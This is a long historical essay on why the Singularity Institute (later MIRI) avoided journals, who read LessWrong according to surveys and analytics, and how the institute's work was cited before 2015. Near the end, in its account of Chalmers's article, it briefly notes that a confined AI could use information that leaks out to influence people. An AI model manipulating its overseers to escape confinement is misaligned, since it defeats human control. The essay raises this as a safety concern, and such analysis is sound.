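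A web document could therefore find academic readers, but its author could also submit it to a journal. One reader asked why Bostrom's preprints were an argument against journal publication, since journals had presumably later printed them. Muehlhauser answered that many of Yudkowsky's papers had had a large impact without appearing in a journal. He also gave a reason unrelated to readership, that publishing directly was easier.

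By 2012 Muehlhauser had dropped the readership argument. The institute put all its papers on its own website, where he said far more people read them than in the journals and books. He now wanted refereeing to reach busy scientists who get unsolicited theories every month and use peer review to decide which to read. The writer who had listed the eleven reasons doubted that a lack of peer review was what put such scientists off, and asked who they were. Muehlhauser said he was still collecting examples and did not yet have permission to share them.

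He did name two people, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had come to the subject through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 journal article. This is thin evidence, because neither case involved a paper by the institute, and Bostrom's argument may have mattered more to them than the article's peer review. Another reader, whose interest had grown because of Bostrom's papers, gave peer review some of the credit but was more impressed by how clear, rigorous and self-contained the papers were.

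### Time and effort

Muehlhauser's second reason was that journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise. For a paper on Friendly AI, he had downloaded every article he could find on about ten keywords, skimmed them all, and read the important ones closely. He called such work "often a godawful slog" in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*.

In December Muehlhauser added that most of the time spent on an article often comes after a journal has accepted it. He thought the institute could better spend those dozens of hours on new ideas. This is an odd claim, because authors normally do most of their revising before acceptance. In March he had written that he had never published in a philosophy journal. A better example of how long publishing can take came up in the 2012 discussion, where a graduate student had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying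 to get one paper published. Muehlhauser replied that the institute could try another journal.

A commenter on the April list asked how much extra work it takes to make an existing article fit for a journal. That depends on what the author would have written otherwise. A careful working paper with references might need only reformatting and a round of revisions. CEV, which has no references, would need a full literature search. Muehlhauser came to see that search as a benefit, and said in 2012 that writing papers forced him to be clearer and to connect his arguments to published evidence.

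Another commenter on the April list thought referees had a similar effect. An author who gets detailed criticism usually sends back a better paper, and one who expects referees is less likely to exaggerate or describe earlier work selectively. Unlike specialists, readers from other fields mostly cannot check for these faults themselves, so they have more reason to care whether a paper has passed review.

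### Referees and new ideas

Muehlhauser also complained that reviewers were biased and that journals were averse to novelty. The list of eleven reasons added that most journals let referees see who wrote a paper, which favours people at prestigious universities. However, an academic had told Muehlhauser in March 2011 that most journals hide the author's name, so affiliation would not matter. Practice varies by field, and philosophy journals hide names more often than most science journals do.

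Neither the April list nor the December video mentions an institute paper that referees had rejected for being too strange. Papers on ordinary subjects could also be hard to publish. Dai recalled spending a month or two, as an intern at an industrial laboratory, writing up a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic tool, and called the attempt to publish it his "horror story". An experimental psychologist who joined the 2012 discussion accepted that funders favour ideas close to the mainstream, but considered this a necessary defence against cranks. By then Muehlhauser thought plenty of journals would accept the kind of papers the institute wrote.

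After the April list appeared, readers argued about whether unpublished work could count as science. One paraphrased a speaker at a sceptics' conference who had said that such work might be correct but was not science. Another gave the counterexample of Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv and never sent it to a journal. A third replied that refereed accounts of the proof had since appeared, and that the prize for solving the problem required peer-reviewed publication.

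Perelman's case gives the institute only limited support. Other mathematicians could check his proof line by line, which nobody can do with an argument about what a superintelligence would want. He also already had a reputation, and one commenter wondered whether anyone would have noticed the proof if he had been "some guy".

### Working through established academics

The last item on the April list was that the institute could collaborate with academics who already knew how to get published, and influence what they wrote. Carl Shulman was doing this. A commenter suggested that the Singularity Institute leave journal writing to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another asked whether a paper co-authored by Shulman would still count as the Singularity Institute publishing in a journal. Muehlhauser said that in a sense it would, but that Shulman had so far usually appeared in the acknowledgements.

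This reason fits the later record best of the four, since half of the institute's journal articles up to 2015 had an author from Oxford. But someone who is only thanked in a paper gains little credibility from it, and Muehlhauser's first reason for wanting journal articles had been credibility with donors. The arrangement also depended on finding academics who wanted to write about the same topics, and it produced no journal article on the institute's mathematical work.

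### Delay and paywalls

In the December video, Muehlhauser estimated that journal publication causes a delay of four months to two years. He contrasted this with the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers started on his blog in January 2009 by inviting anyone to help with an unsolved mathematical problem. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments totaling more than 170,000 words, and by the end Gowers was confident that they had solved it. Muehlhauser said that the institute had already done something similar, though more slowly, when LessWrong's readers worked on Yudkowsky's open problems in decision theory.

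The comparison with Polymath is good evidence for discussing unfinished mathematics in public, but weaker evidence against journals. The Polymath participants published their proof in 2012 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. The decision theorists on LessWrong had no comparable paper.

In a thread from around 2010, Dai wrote that a scientific description should let readers find any flaws, and that Yudkowsky's notes on timeless decision theory gave an intuitive grasp of it but too little detail for that. Someone who got stuck trying to reconstruct the theory would not know whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that a competent reader who knew the standard literature could get as far as he had. He said he could have attached Greek letters to the unfinished parts, but he thought other decision theorists had fooled themselves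 that way and stopped noticing what they still had to work out. This was a fair reason not to present the theory as complete, but he could still have set out the finished parts in one place and listed the gaps.

Preprints remove most of the delay for readers, and the institute already used them. A commenter in 2012 explained, and Muehlhauser agreed, that researchers circulate drafts for discussion and then publish to establish a version everyone can refer to. The psychologist similarly said that academics exchange new ideas mainly at conferences and in talks. So a journal's slowness matters less than it seems, because few researchers wait for the printed article before discussing it.

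People outside LessWrong were impatient with papers too. In *Waste papers*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson hoped that the internet would make traditional papers obsolete as well as printed journals. He wanted to replace them with permanent archives of the kind of email exchange that co-authors have, in which one proposes a proof and the other asks how it handles the difficult cases. He thought such a discussion could be as reliable as the finished paper if the participants were serious researchers. LessWrong also archived its discussions, and commenters asked questions, but often none of them were specialists.

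Paywalls were a separate complaint, since journals commonly charged $30 or more for an article and a research project might need hundreds. After the March post, a reader checked the fifteen journals Muehlhauser had suggested and found only two that seemed free to read. Muehlhauser answered that the institute could ask for permission to put its papers on its website, as it had with Yudkowsky's chapters in expensive academic books. This solved the problem for readers of the institute's papers, but the institute's researchers still needed access to papers published by others.

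### Secrecy

Some results might be dangerous to publish. In 2011 a LessWrong reader told Muehlhauser that there should be a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years. Muehlhauser liked the idea but thought the textbook should not explain how to build highly dangerous AI, for the same reason that nobody would want a scientist to publish instructions for an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

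The institute had made a similar argument about inventions earlier that year. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff and asked why the institute had no patents or commercial products. They answered that they wanted Friendly AI to be built before the unfriendly kind, so spreading knowledge that would help anyone build a general AI could work against them. Karnofsky was sceptical because he thought people with unusual insight into AI should be able to produce something harmless and useful along the way, such as a program for speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed but said they might change their minds.

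Yudkowsky suggested that secrecy covered more than inventions. In the thread from around 2010, he said timeless decision theory was one of his few projects that he could talk about openly. But Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that few people would believe the institute could do research if it told them only that Yudkowsky had done some work with Marcello Herreshoff that it could never reveal.

Concern about dangerous results gives no reason to prefer a website to a journal. A dangerous result would reach more people on a free website than behind a paywall, so concern about its effects is a reason not to publish it at all. Secrecy may explain why some work is missing from the record, but outsiders cannot distinguish a result that was too dangerous to release from one that was never finished. At least some of the unpublished work was safe enough to release later, such as the older method in the 2013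 paper on tiling agents.

### Rewriting CEV for a philosophy journal

Muehlhauser's most detailed example of what journals would require was CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, he imagined writing the CEV paper with Yudkowsky for a journal in 2004.

The authors would start by naming the subject, which was how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. Muehlhauser estimated that only about two dozen works on this existed in 2004, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". They would cite these works, choose a term and define it.

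Muehlhauser would next have replaced "volition" with a term from the large literature philosophers already had on "informed desires", and cited the philosophers who used it. In CEV's example, Fred wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box. A philosopher would say that he wants the diamond as an end and the box only as a means to it. If he were fully informed, he would want the other box.

"Extrapolation" was harder to translate because Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had used it in two senses. In the first, a person's ends stay the same and only their beliefs change. For example, Fred learns where the diamond is and changes his request. In the second, the ends themselves change. CEV also asks what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", and someone who had lived that life might no longer care about diamonds. Muehlhauser cited work by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder on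 how the brain's reward signals can make a person want something for its own sake that they once wanted only as a means.

The paper would also replace the smaller terms "spread" and "muddle" with "uncertainty" and "inconsistency". Where Yudkowsky relied on readers' intuitions about how complicated human wishes are, the paper would cite the neuroscience of pleasure and desire. Muehlhauser would then have tried journals such as *Minds and Machines*, and more prestigious ones only after a couple of successes.

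Much of this is a matter of wording. Replacing "spread" with "uncertainty" makes an argument easier to follow but no stronger. The two senses of "extrapolation", however, differ in substance, because they need different safeguards. An AI can check what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was by telling him and asking again. It cannot so easily check what he would want after years of change, because the person he is now may reject it. Yudkowsky knew about this problem and responded to it with CEV's measure of "distance". But because he used one word for both processes, readers could easily assume that the second, which is much more doubtful, was as sensible as the diamond example.

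Readers disagreed about how much the distinction mattered. One expected it to matter less for CEV than for ordinary human decisions, since CEV was meant to largely work out what people ought to want. That reader asked for a short, self-contained explanation, but Muehlhauser thought he had already given one. He also reported that Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful and had left it out because the CEV paper did not go into enough detail about how to carry out the proposal.

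Dai's response is better evidence that the literature was useful. He searched for the philosophers' terms and found that some of his own objections to CEV were standard objections to theories of this kind. He asked how Yudkowsky had improved on those theories. Muehlhauser replied that CEV was more ambitious than any of them and therefore probably more problematic. He said he did not know whether it overcame the standard objections, and admitted that he had tried to read it several times and given up in confusion. If Yudkowsky had used the usual terms and references, Dai could have started from the published objections instead of working some of them out again.

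Yudkowsky agreed that CEV needed rewriting, but he wanted to write for the general public and competent researchers on general AI, not for philosophers. He suggested that after publishing in a philosophy journal, an author would have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand the ideas, including the philosophers. Muehlhauser had recommended a paper by David Sobel on informed desires, but Yudkowsky stopped reading it after a couple of pages. Muehlhauser granted that the paper was hard to read but said that Bostrom wrote clearly for journals, and Yudkowsky agreed. Muehlhauser also thought the AI researchers Yudkowsky wanted to reach were the people who read *Minds and Machines*.

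They also disagreed about substance. Yudkowsky said he would reject without discussion any work that did not assume "analytic naturalism", roughly the view that moral words can be defined by facts about the natural world, because nobody could turn such work into a computer program. A referee in moral philosophy would have wanted an argument for this assumption, since many philosophers reject it. Muehlhauser later used much of the literature he had recommended in his chapter with Louie Helm, so his advice affected the institute's published work, though CEV itself did not change.

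### Shortages of money, training and willingness

In March 2011 a reader asked why the institute was not already writing for journals. Yudkowsky replied, "We don't have anyone who can except Carl Shulman and myself," and he was busy with a book. He thought a professor might be able to supervise a young researcher in the visiting fellows programme, but hiring one would not be easy. Most of the reasons above, by contrast, assume that the institute could have written for journals and chose not to.

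The institute was small, spending about $500,000 a year according to the notes of Karnofsky's interview. Four full-time salaries came to $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, and provided room and board, plus $1,500 a month for some fellows. Salaries and the programme together left under $100,000 for everything else. Half of the previous year's income, or somewhat less, had come from Peter Thiel.

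In December Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", because the institute had done the thinking but lacked people to write it up. MIRI's list has eight articles and reports for 2012, and at that rate the backlog would have taken four or five years to clear. But this shortage affected working papers as much as journal articles, so it does more to explain why the institute published so little than why it chose to publish where it did.

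Training had more to do with the choice of where to publish. According to the list of eleven reasons, Anna Salamon was the only one of the institute's directors and staff in 2012 with an academic background, and she had left her doctoral programme to join. Few of them could have learned from a supervisor which journals to try or how to answer a referee. Yudkowsky had repeatedly offered to write a doctoral thesis on problems like Newcomb's if a university would let him do it without years of classes. Someone suggested British research degrees, but admitted that they were hard to enter without an undergraduate degree. On another occasion, Yudkowsky said that timeless decision theory would take a long series of posts to explain, and was not his highest priority unless someone offered him a doctorate for it. A reader replied that nobody would offer and that he had to ask.

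The institute had also made little use of its official advisers, although advice from people who regularly published in journals would have cost very little. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 critique, Muehlhauser recalled phoning the advisers when he became executive director. Most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. A colleague added that lack of funding did not explain the institute's difficulties, and admitted to having lacked the ability to run it.

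Yudkowsky was also unwilling to publish formally. In the thread from around 2010, a critic told him that unpublished research does not count. He answered that he had to resist his natural inclination to walk out on academia altogether over such a rule. He preferred to deal with the smart academics who were willing to discuss a blog post. He also expected critics to raise their demands each time he met one, asking next for prominent supporters and then for agreement from the whole field.

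Dai also disliked status games, but he pointed out that he could ignore them because he did not need anyone's money. The institute depended on donors who could not judge a decision theory themselves and so had to rely on signs of status. Yudkowsky accepted this but said that other work came first.

He was happy for others at the institute to publish, but he thought those working directly on Friendly AI should have a firm rule against spending time on publishing. The lack of journal articles from the mathematical programme fits that rule, though several of his colleagues sent their work to conferences.

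### Reasons given years later

All these explanations date from 2009 or later, so they are weak evidence of why the institute published its first documents the way it did. Muehlhauser had no part in those decisions, and his April list consisted of reasons other people had recently given him. When a reader asked whether he had only just heard these reasons or had come to find them more persuasive, he said both, and that he probably would not take the time to elaborate. New members of an organisation often hear good reasons for its existing practices, but these may not be the original reasons.

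The explanation could also depend on who was asking. In February 2011, when Karnofsky wanted visible achievements, the staff told him they were pushing to get into academic journals to prove themselves. That December, when LessWrong readers asked about the institute's lack of rigour, its new director told them that most of its output should be blog posts and working papers. Both statements may have been sincere, since the staff had changed in between and colleagues can disagree, but neither shows what Yudkowsky was thinking ten years earlier.

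He seems to have wanted academic readers, since his announcements from that time invited them to discuss CFAI and he was soon circulating a chapter meant for an academic book. He may never have decided against journals in those years. He had no university post but did have his own website, so he may simply have published his work where it was easiest.

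## Who read it: reader surveys and web traffic

LessWrong's records give some idea of the readership Muehlhauser claimed for web publication. The site's readers answered five surveys between 2009 and 2014, and Google Analytics counted visits from February 2009. The institute does not seem to have published download counts for its own papers, and there are no comparable traffic figures for Overcoming Bias. The audience for the blog posts is therefore much easier to describe than that for CFAI or the technical reports.

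### Five surveys of LessWrong

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote on LessWrong as "Yvain", ran the surveys, each time putting up a post that asked readers to fill in an online form. In 2014 he invited anyone who thought of themselves as part of the site, including people who never wrote there, and offered a cash prize. By custom, users upvoted people who commented that they had finished the survey. The respondents were people who saw the post and were willing to answer a long list of questions, not a random sample.

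The first survey, in spring 2009, got 166 responses. According to *Survey Results* (2009), the average respondent had followed LessWrong or Overcoming Bias for 13.6 months and had read about half of Overcoming Bias. The estimate of half is rough because Alexander had to turn answers such as "most of it" into percentages. Of the 114 respondents with an opinion on the singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's. In response to Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem, 53 of 124 said they would pay the $100.

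The next survey, in 2011, had more than six times as many respondents. The table gives the main figures from then on.

| Survey | Days open | Respondents | In AI | With a PhD | Students | Read nearly all the Sequences | Came through the Harry Potter story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 33 | 1,090 | 43 | 65 | 470 | 253 | 196 |
| 2012 | 23 | 1,195 | 39 | 71 | 476 | 306 | 262 |
| 2013 | 40 | 1,636 | 47 | 90 | 661 | 419 | 400 |
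| 2014 | 27 | 1,503 | 42 | 105 | 553 | 427 | 385 |

The last column refers to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online story in which Yudkowsky makes Harry a young scientist. It brought in 18% of respondents in 2011 and 26% in 2014. Over the same period, the share who had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days fell from 28% to 14%. Hardly any respondents found the site through a university, and according to *2011 Survey Results*, only one had heard of LessWrong in a class.

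The fall in responses in 2014 probably does not mean readers were leaving, because the 2013 survey stayed open 13 days longer. But the respondents changed from year to year. In 2013 only 39% said they had taken an earlier survey.

Many regular users also skipped the survey. In 2012 about 600 respondents had written at least one comment on the site, while by a separate count, 1,390 accounts had written ten or more. Some of those accounts belonged to people who had left, so the gap overstates how many users skipped the survey.

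### The readers of 2014

The typical respondent in *2014 Survey Results* was a young man who worked with computers or was still studying. The median age was 26, and 87% of respondents were male. Practical computing was the most common profession, with 477 people. Another 121 were in mathematics, 106 in academic computing other than AI, 42 in AI and 36 in philosophy. Of all respondents, 105 (7%) had doctorates and 86 taught at universities.

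Half of the respondents, 749 people, had never written a post or a comment. Such readers do not appear in comment threads, so the surveys are the best evidence that there were many of them.

Among the respondents, 427 had read all or almost all of the Sequences, 242 had read about three-quarters, and 148 had read none. Most of those 148 had not known that the Sequences existed. More people had finished the Harry Potter story (897) than had read most of the Sequences (669). Alexander's reading questions covered those two works but not the institute's papers, so the answers do not show how many respondents had read a technical report.

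Respondents also rated MIRI from 1 to 5 on two statements. Their wording appears in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey* (2014), a closely related questionnaire that Alexander wrote for readers of his own blog. The first statement, that MIRI's mission of doing mathematical research relevant to Friendly AI is very important, received a mean rating of 3.90 from 1,412 people. The second, that MIRI is well run and pursues its goals effectively, whether or not one agrees with them, received a mean of 3.23 from 1,336 people. Its median was 3, the middle of the scale, which is also the natural answer for someone who doesn't know how well MIRI is run.

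The higher rating for the mission is not an independent endorsement either. Alexander noticed that people who agreed with MIRI also tended to hold other views that Yudkowsky had defended in the Sequences. For example, people who gave a high probability to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics rated the mission somewhat higher (correlation 0.26). That interpretation has nothing to do with whether mathematical research on AI is important, so the correlation probably reflects a general tendency to agree with Yudkowsky.

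Asked which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out most of humanity, even these readers chose an engineered pandemic (310 votes) more often than unfriendly AI (244), which came only slightly ahead of nuclear war (239). An engineered pandemic and AI had also ranked first and second in 2011, with 194 and 180 votes.

A reader who analysed the 2011 data combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences people had read into a measure of attachment to LessWrong. Respondents who scored higher on this measure were more likely to choose AI. The posts may have persuaded them, or people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to stay and keep reading. Surveying each person only once cannot separate these explanations.

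### What 42 people in AI can show

Of the 1,503 respondents, 42 (2.8%) were in AI. This is the closest the surveys come to counting the specialists the institute most needed to reach. If Alexander had drawn his respondents at random from all LessWrong readers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 2.0% to 3.6%.

But people chose whether to respond, and that could matter more than chance. Suppose readers in AI were busier than the rest and half as likely to fill in the form. There would then be twice as many of them for every other reader, and their true share would be:

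84 / (84 + 1,461) ≈ 5.4%

If they were instead twice as likely to respond, perhaps because the subject interested them, the share would be:

21 / (21 + 1,461) ≈ 1.4%

Nothing in the results favours one of these assumptions over the other.

The figure is more useful as a minimum. If respondents answered truthfully, at least 42 people in AI knew LessWrong well enough to take its survey. But respondents gave the area in which they "work or study", so the 42 could include undergraduates taking AI courses. If people in AI were typical of all respondents, about 15 of the 42 were students and about 12 had read nearly all of the Sequences. Alexander's summary gives neither number for people in AI.

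The 2.8% figure is not the share of AI researchers who read LessWrong, which depends on the size of the whole field. If 10,000 people had worked in AI at the time, the 42 respondents would be 0.4% of them, and the true share of readers would be higher because some readers in the field must have skipped the survey.

Between 2011 and 2014 the number of survey respondents rose by 413, while the number in AI went from 43 to 42. The Harry Potter story and links from other blogs were bringing new people to the site, but there is no sign that they were bringing more AI specialists. The number of respondents with doctorates did grow, from 65 to 105.

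### Page views and the most popular posts

*LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* reports 52.2 million page views in 19.7 million sessions, or between two and three pages a session. Traffic declined from early 2012, but the site still had 1,756,899 unique visitors that year, about 1,470 for every person who took the 2012 survey.

Analytics software of this kind counts browsers, not people, so someone with a laptop and a phone may count as two visitors. It also counts anyone who clicks a search result and leaves at once, so not every visitor is a reader. Applying the survey percentages to these visitors would be absurd, since 2.8% of them would be about 49,000 people in AI.

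The ten most-viewed posts give a better idea of what people came for. "Unique" views count a page only once per session.

| Post | Page views | Unique page views |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't Get Offended" | 681,000 | 128,000 |
| "How to Be Happy" | 551,000 | 482,000 |
| "How to Beat Procrastination" | 378,000 | 342,000 |
| "The Best Textbooks on Every Subject" | 266,000 | 233,000 |
| "Do you have High-Functioning Asperger's Syndrome?" | 188,000 | 168,000 |
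| "Superhero Bias" | 169,000 | 154,000 |
| "The Quantum Physics Sequence" | 157,000 | 130,000 |
| "Bayesian Judo" | 140,000 | 126,000 |
| "An Alien God" | 125,000 | 113,000 |
| "An Intuitive Explanation of Quantum Mechanics" | 123,000 | 106,000 |

None of these posts is mainly about AI, and neither are any of the next ten. "Bayesian Judo" starts with a dinner-party argument about whether AI is possible, but it is about how people defend their beliefs. Two instalments of "Three Worlds Collide", a story about aliens with non-human values, appear lower down, as does a series about what would make a distant future worth living in. Both are relevant to what an AI should value, but a reader could finish either without learning what the institute was working on. The rest of the second ten includes posts on Bayes' theorem, school exams and finding a job.

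The top twenty posts account for only about 7% of all page views, so posts on AI may together have had a large audience. But the twentieth post had 95,000 views, and no single post on AI can have had more than that in nearly eight years.

Search traffic explains some of the ranking. A commenter pointed out that "Don't Get Offended" ranked high on Google for those words. LessWrong members had given the post a score of just 32, and another post in the top twenty had a score of 4.

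Karnofsky's critique of the institute was the highest-scoring post on LessWrong at the end of 2012, but it had 9,334 unique page views that year, compared with 228,747 for "How to Be Happy". That post and two others, on procrastination and textbooks, were the three most viewed of 2012. None was about AI, though Muehlhauser, who was running the institute that year, wrote all three. One respondent to the 2012 survey described LessWrong as a site where people interested in social skills and people interested in AI theory were "not noticing each other".

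### From reader to donor or researcher

A small audience could still be valuable to the institute if some readers donated or came to work there. Muehlhauser was one reader who joined the staff. More respondents to LessWrong's 2011 survey had found the site through his blog, Common Sense Atheism, than through any other blog. Nate Soares, who posted reviews on LessWrong of textbooks from MIRI's reading list, succeeded him as executive director in 2015. These two examples don't show how many readers went on to work at the institute.

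In the 2014 survey, 1,011 people reported how much they had given to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality in the past year. The mean was $512, for a total of about $517,000. At least three-quarters of them had given nothing, and a few large gifts probably account for much of the total. The total was about what MIRI had spent in 2011, so even a few readers who gave large amounts could make a difference to its finances.

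Some of this money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. In the 2013 LessWrong survey, respondents who identified with the movement had given the two organisations an average of $800, compared with $53 for other respondents.

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, included 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. Of these, 255 (31%) had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than twice as many as had heard of it from a friend. LessWrong had helped 316 become more involved. Reducing AI risk was a cause supported by 332, compared with 579 for poverty, and 77 had donated to MIRI, the fourth most common choice of charity.

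The 31% is probably too high, because at least 288 of the 813 had reached the questionnaire through a link on LessWrong. In the forum discussion of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, a critic expected LessWrong readers to be heavily over-represented because LessWrong had advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed it to its members, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

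The sample still gives a rough minimum for the share of members whom LessWrong introduced to the movement. Hurford and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the movement had between 1,000 and 2,000 members. If it had 2,000, and LessWrong had introduced only the 255 in the sample, LessWrong's share would be about 13%. 80,000 Hours had also surveyed its own users, and LessWrong came second among the places where they had learned about the movement.

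By 2020, LessWrong had lost that position. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 How People Get Involved in EA* reports that personal contacts were the most common introduction (16%), followed by 80,000 Hours (13%), and that LessWrong's share had dropped since the year before. In one of the later surveys, LessWrong had still introduced 26% of those who supported work on AI and the long-term future, compared with 12% of all respondents.

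The closest available survey of what drew researchers to the field also dates from 2020. Open Philanthropy invited people who were doing, or might do, work meant to benefit the long-term future, and 217 responded. AI safety is a large part of such work, but not all the respondents were researchers. Eli Rose, who analysed the answers, found that Yudkowsky's writings were among the strongest influences on respondents, along with those of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong as a whole ranked in a second tier.

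Open Philanthropy reported that the median respondent first encountered ideas of this kind in 2015, at age 20. About half therefore encountered them during the institute's first fifteen years, although the survey focused on people who had become known in the field more recently. Respondents were somewhat more likely than effective altruists in general to have started with LessWrong or the Harry Potter story. The answers do not show how many went on to read a MIRI paper, or whether one mattered to them.

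Rose warned that the data came mainly from success stories, since anyone these ideas had driven away completely would not have been invited. Even those who stayed reacted negatively more often to books, websites and organisations associated with the rationalist community than to others. The people who left are harder to trace, but one LessWrong member went through Reddit discussions that linked to the site and found that people brought up the idea in Roko's deleted post far more often than expected, usually to mock it.

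## Citations and academic reception before 2015

The surveys showed that some of LessWrong's readers were academics, but included no question about whether they used the institute's ideas in their own work. Citations are better evidence of that. In October 2014 a critic argued that citations were the best measure of MIRI's success and that MIRI had hardly any.

### The argument about missing citations

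The critic, who wrote on Tumblr as su3su2u1, had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning. Su3su2u1 counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations on MIRI's website, and thought most physics students publish that many papers on their own in about half the time. Scott Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI several years earlier, reproduced much of the exchange in *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014).

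The complaint about citations was more serious, because MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its problems, and researchers cite the work they build on. Su3su2u1 therefore saw citations as a direct measure of whether MIRI's outreach had worked, and endorsements from Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk as evidence only of its skill at publicity. To Su3su2u1, nobody in academia seemed to be paying attention outside an "echo chamber" in which MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute cited each other. Su3su2u1 added that one of their own physics papers had more citations than all of MIRI's journal articles together. The critic was anonymous, so readers could not check this, but it is quite possible, since MIRI's oldest journal articles dated from 2012.

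People in this circle cited one another. Muehlhauser and Helm cite nine works to support the opening warning of their chapter on machine ethics. The institute's staff and associates wrote or co-wrote four of these, including another chapter by Muehlhauser in the same book. A fifth is by Bostrom. The rest are by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the judge Richard Posner, the economist David Friedman and the philosopher David Chalmers. A citation database would count four citations of the institute's work from that passage.

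Alexander replied that such a small circle of citations is normal in a small subject. He was studying a psychiatric questionnaire at the time, and the three or four teams that worked on it mostly wrote for one another. He also thought the circle was a little wider than su3su2u1 had said, because Marcus Hutter, Roman Yampolskiy and Ben Goertzel appeared repeatedly in the citations along with Bostrom. But Yampolskiy was a MIRI research adviser and Goertzel had been its director of research. That leaves only Hutter, a theorist of general AI, as a clear outsider.

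Alexander was right that few people were writing on the subject. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* of 2012 has 82 entries going back to 1863, and 35 of them date from 2001 to 2009. CFAI is one of those 35, so it could have had at most 34 citations from the others. The list leaves out most work on machine ethics, so somewhat more works could have cited CFAI.

This defence is weaker for the mathematical reports, because logicians had been writing about Löb's theorem for more than fifty years. Su3su2u1 found MIRI's work on the theorem interesting and thought it looked right, but did not expect mathematicians to notice it while it remained unreviewed on MIRI's website. Alexander agreed that MIRI should share real mathematical results with other mathematicians. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that Christiano was preparing a publishable version of the paper on truth, and that MIRI wanted to hire a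 science writer to turn its researchers' results into papers.

### What the databases count

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk is among the easiest of the institute's early works to trace, because it appeared in a book from a major academic press. In February 2025, the index PhilPapers listed 35 works that cited it. The three it displayed were dated 2010, 2018 and 2020, so at least two of the 35 came after 2014. PhilPapers mainly covers philosophy and added the chapter only in December 2020, so 35 is a minimum for all fields.

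In June 2026, SciSpace, a general database of research papers, listed 759 citations for eight papers by Yudkowsky and 446 for four by Muehlhauser. Its summary does not name the papers, so it is unclear how many of Muehlhauser's citations are to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the chapter he wrote with Anna Salamon. Yudkowsky's h-index of 7 means that seven of his eight papers have at least seven citations each, but one or two papers could still account for most of his total.

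Databases such as SciSpace can cover an institute that publishes its own work poorly. SciSpace's table of papers by year starts in 2014, but MIRI's own list has 53 earlier articles and reports. SciSpace lists Benya Fallenstein under two spellings of the same first name, with 93 citations under one and 56 under the other. It gives Bill Hibbard 634 citations, but many are probably unrelated to AI risk because he worked for years on software for displaying scientific data.

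Google Scholar searches the web more widely, so it is better at finding citations of documents like CFAI and CEV. But it also counts citations in unrefereed reports, so one MIRI report citing another can look like evidence of academic readership. An author's citations can also include those to work on other subjects. In the discussion of *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a commenter pointed to recent papers that referred to Yudkowsky's tutorial on Bayesian reasoning rather than to his writing on AI.

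All these totals also grow with later interest in the subject. A citation from 2026 counts as much as one from 2009, though only the earlier one is evidence of how academics received the work at the time. The 2026 total of 759 citations therefore does not refute su3su2u1's 2014 complaint. For CFAI, CEV and "Timeless Decision Theory", which the institute published itself, how particular authors used the ideas is more informative than the totals.

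### Chalmers and his critics

David Chalmers, a philosopher well known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit and turned it into an article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) observed that discussion since Good's time had "largely taken place in nonacademic circles", including internet forums. Chalmers divided Good's argument into steps that philosophers could dispute one at a time. The steps go from an AI as intelligent as people, to a more intelligent one, to one as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

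Chalmers credited this argument to Good rather than Yudkowsky, but he credited Yudkowsky with a "useful taxonomy" of what people mean by "singularity". Some, like the inventor Ray Kurzweil, mean that technological change keeps accelerating. Others, like Vernor Vinge, mean a point beyond which nobody can predict the future. A third group means an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had published this classification on the institute's blog in 2007, so a refereed journal article relied on a blog post for the distinction. Chalmers also cited the 2008 chapter. A summary on LessWrong, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, includes CEV in its references, though that alone does not show how much Chalmers used it.

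Chalmers considered making AI safe both by giving it the right values and by confining it to a simulated world until people had studied it. The institute had long argued against relying on confinement, and Chalmers also saw a difficulty with it. People can learn from a confined AI only if some information gets out, and the AI might use that information to influence them.

Chalmers's article had a far larger academic readership than most of the work it cited. The Australian National University's research website lists 427 citations for it. The count of 35 for Yudkowsky's chapter comes from a different database, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Chalmers's article also drew 26 responses in the same journal, which he answered in a long reply in 2012. None of the institute's own papers had received a comparable response from philosophers.

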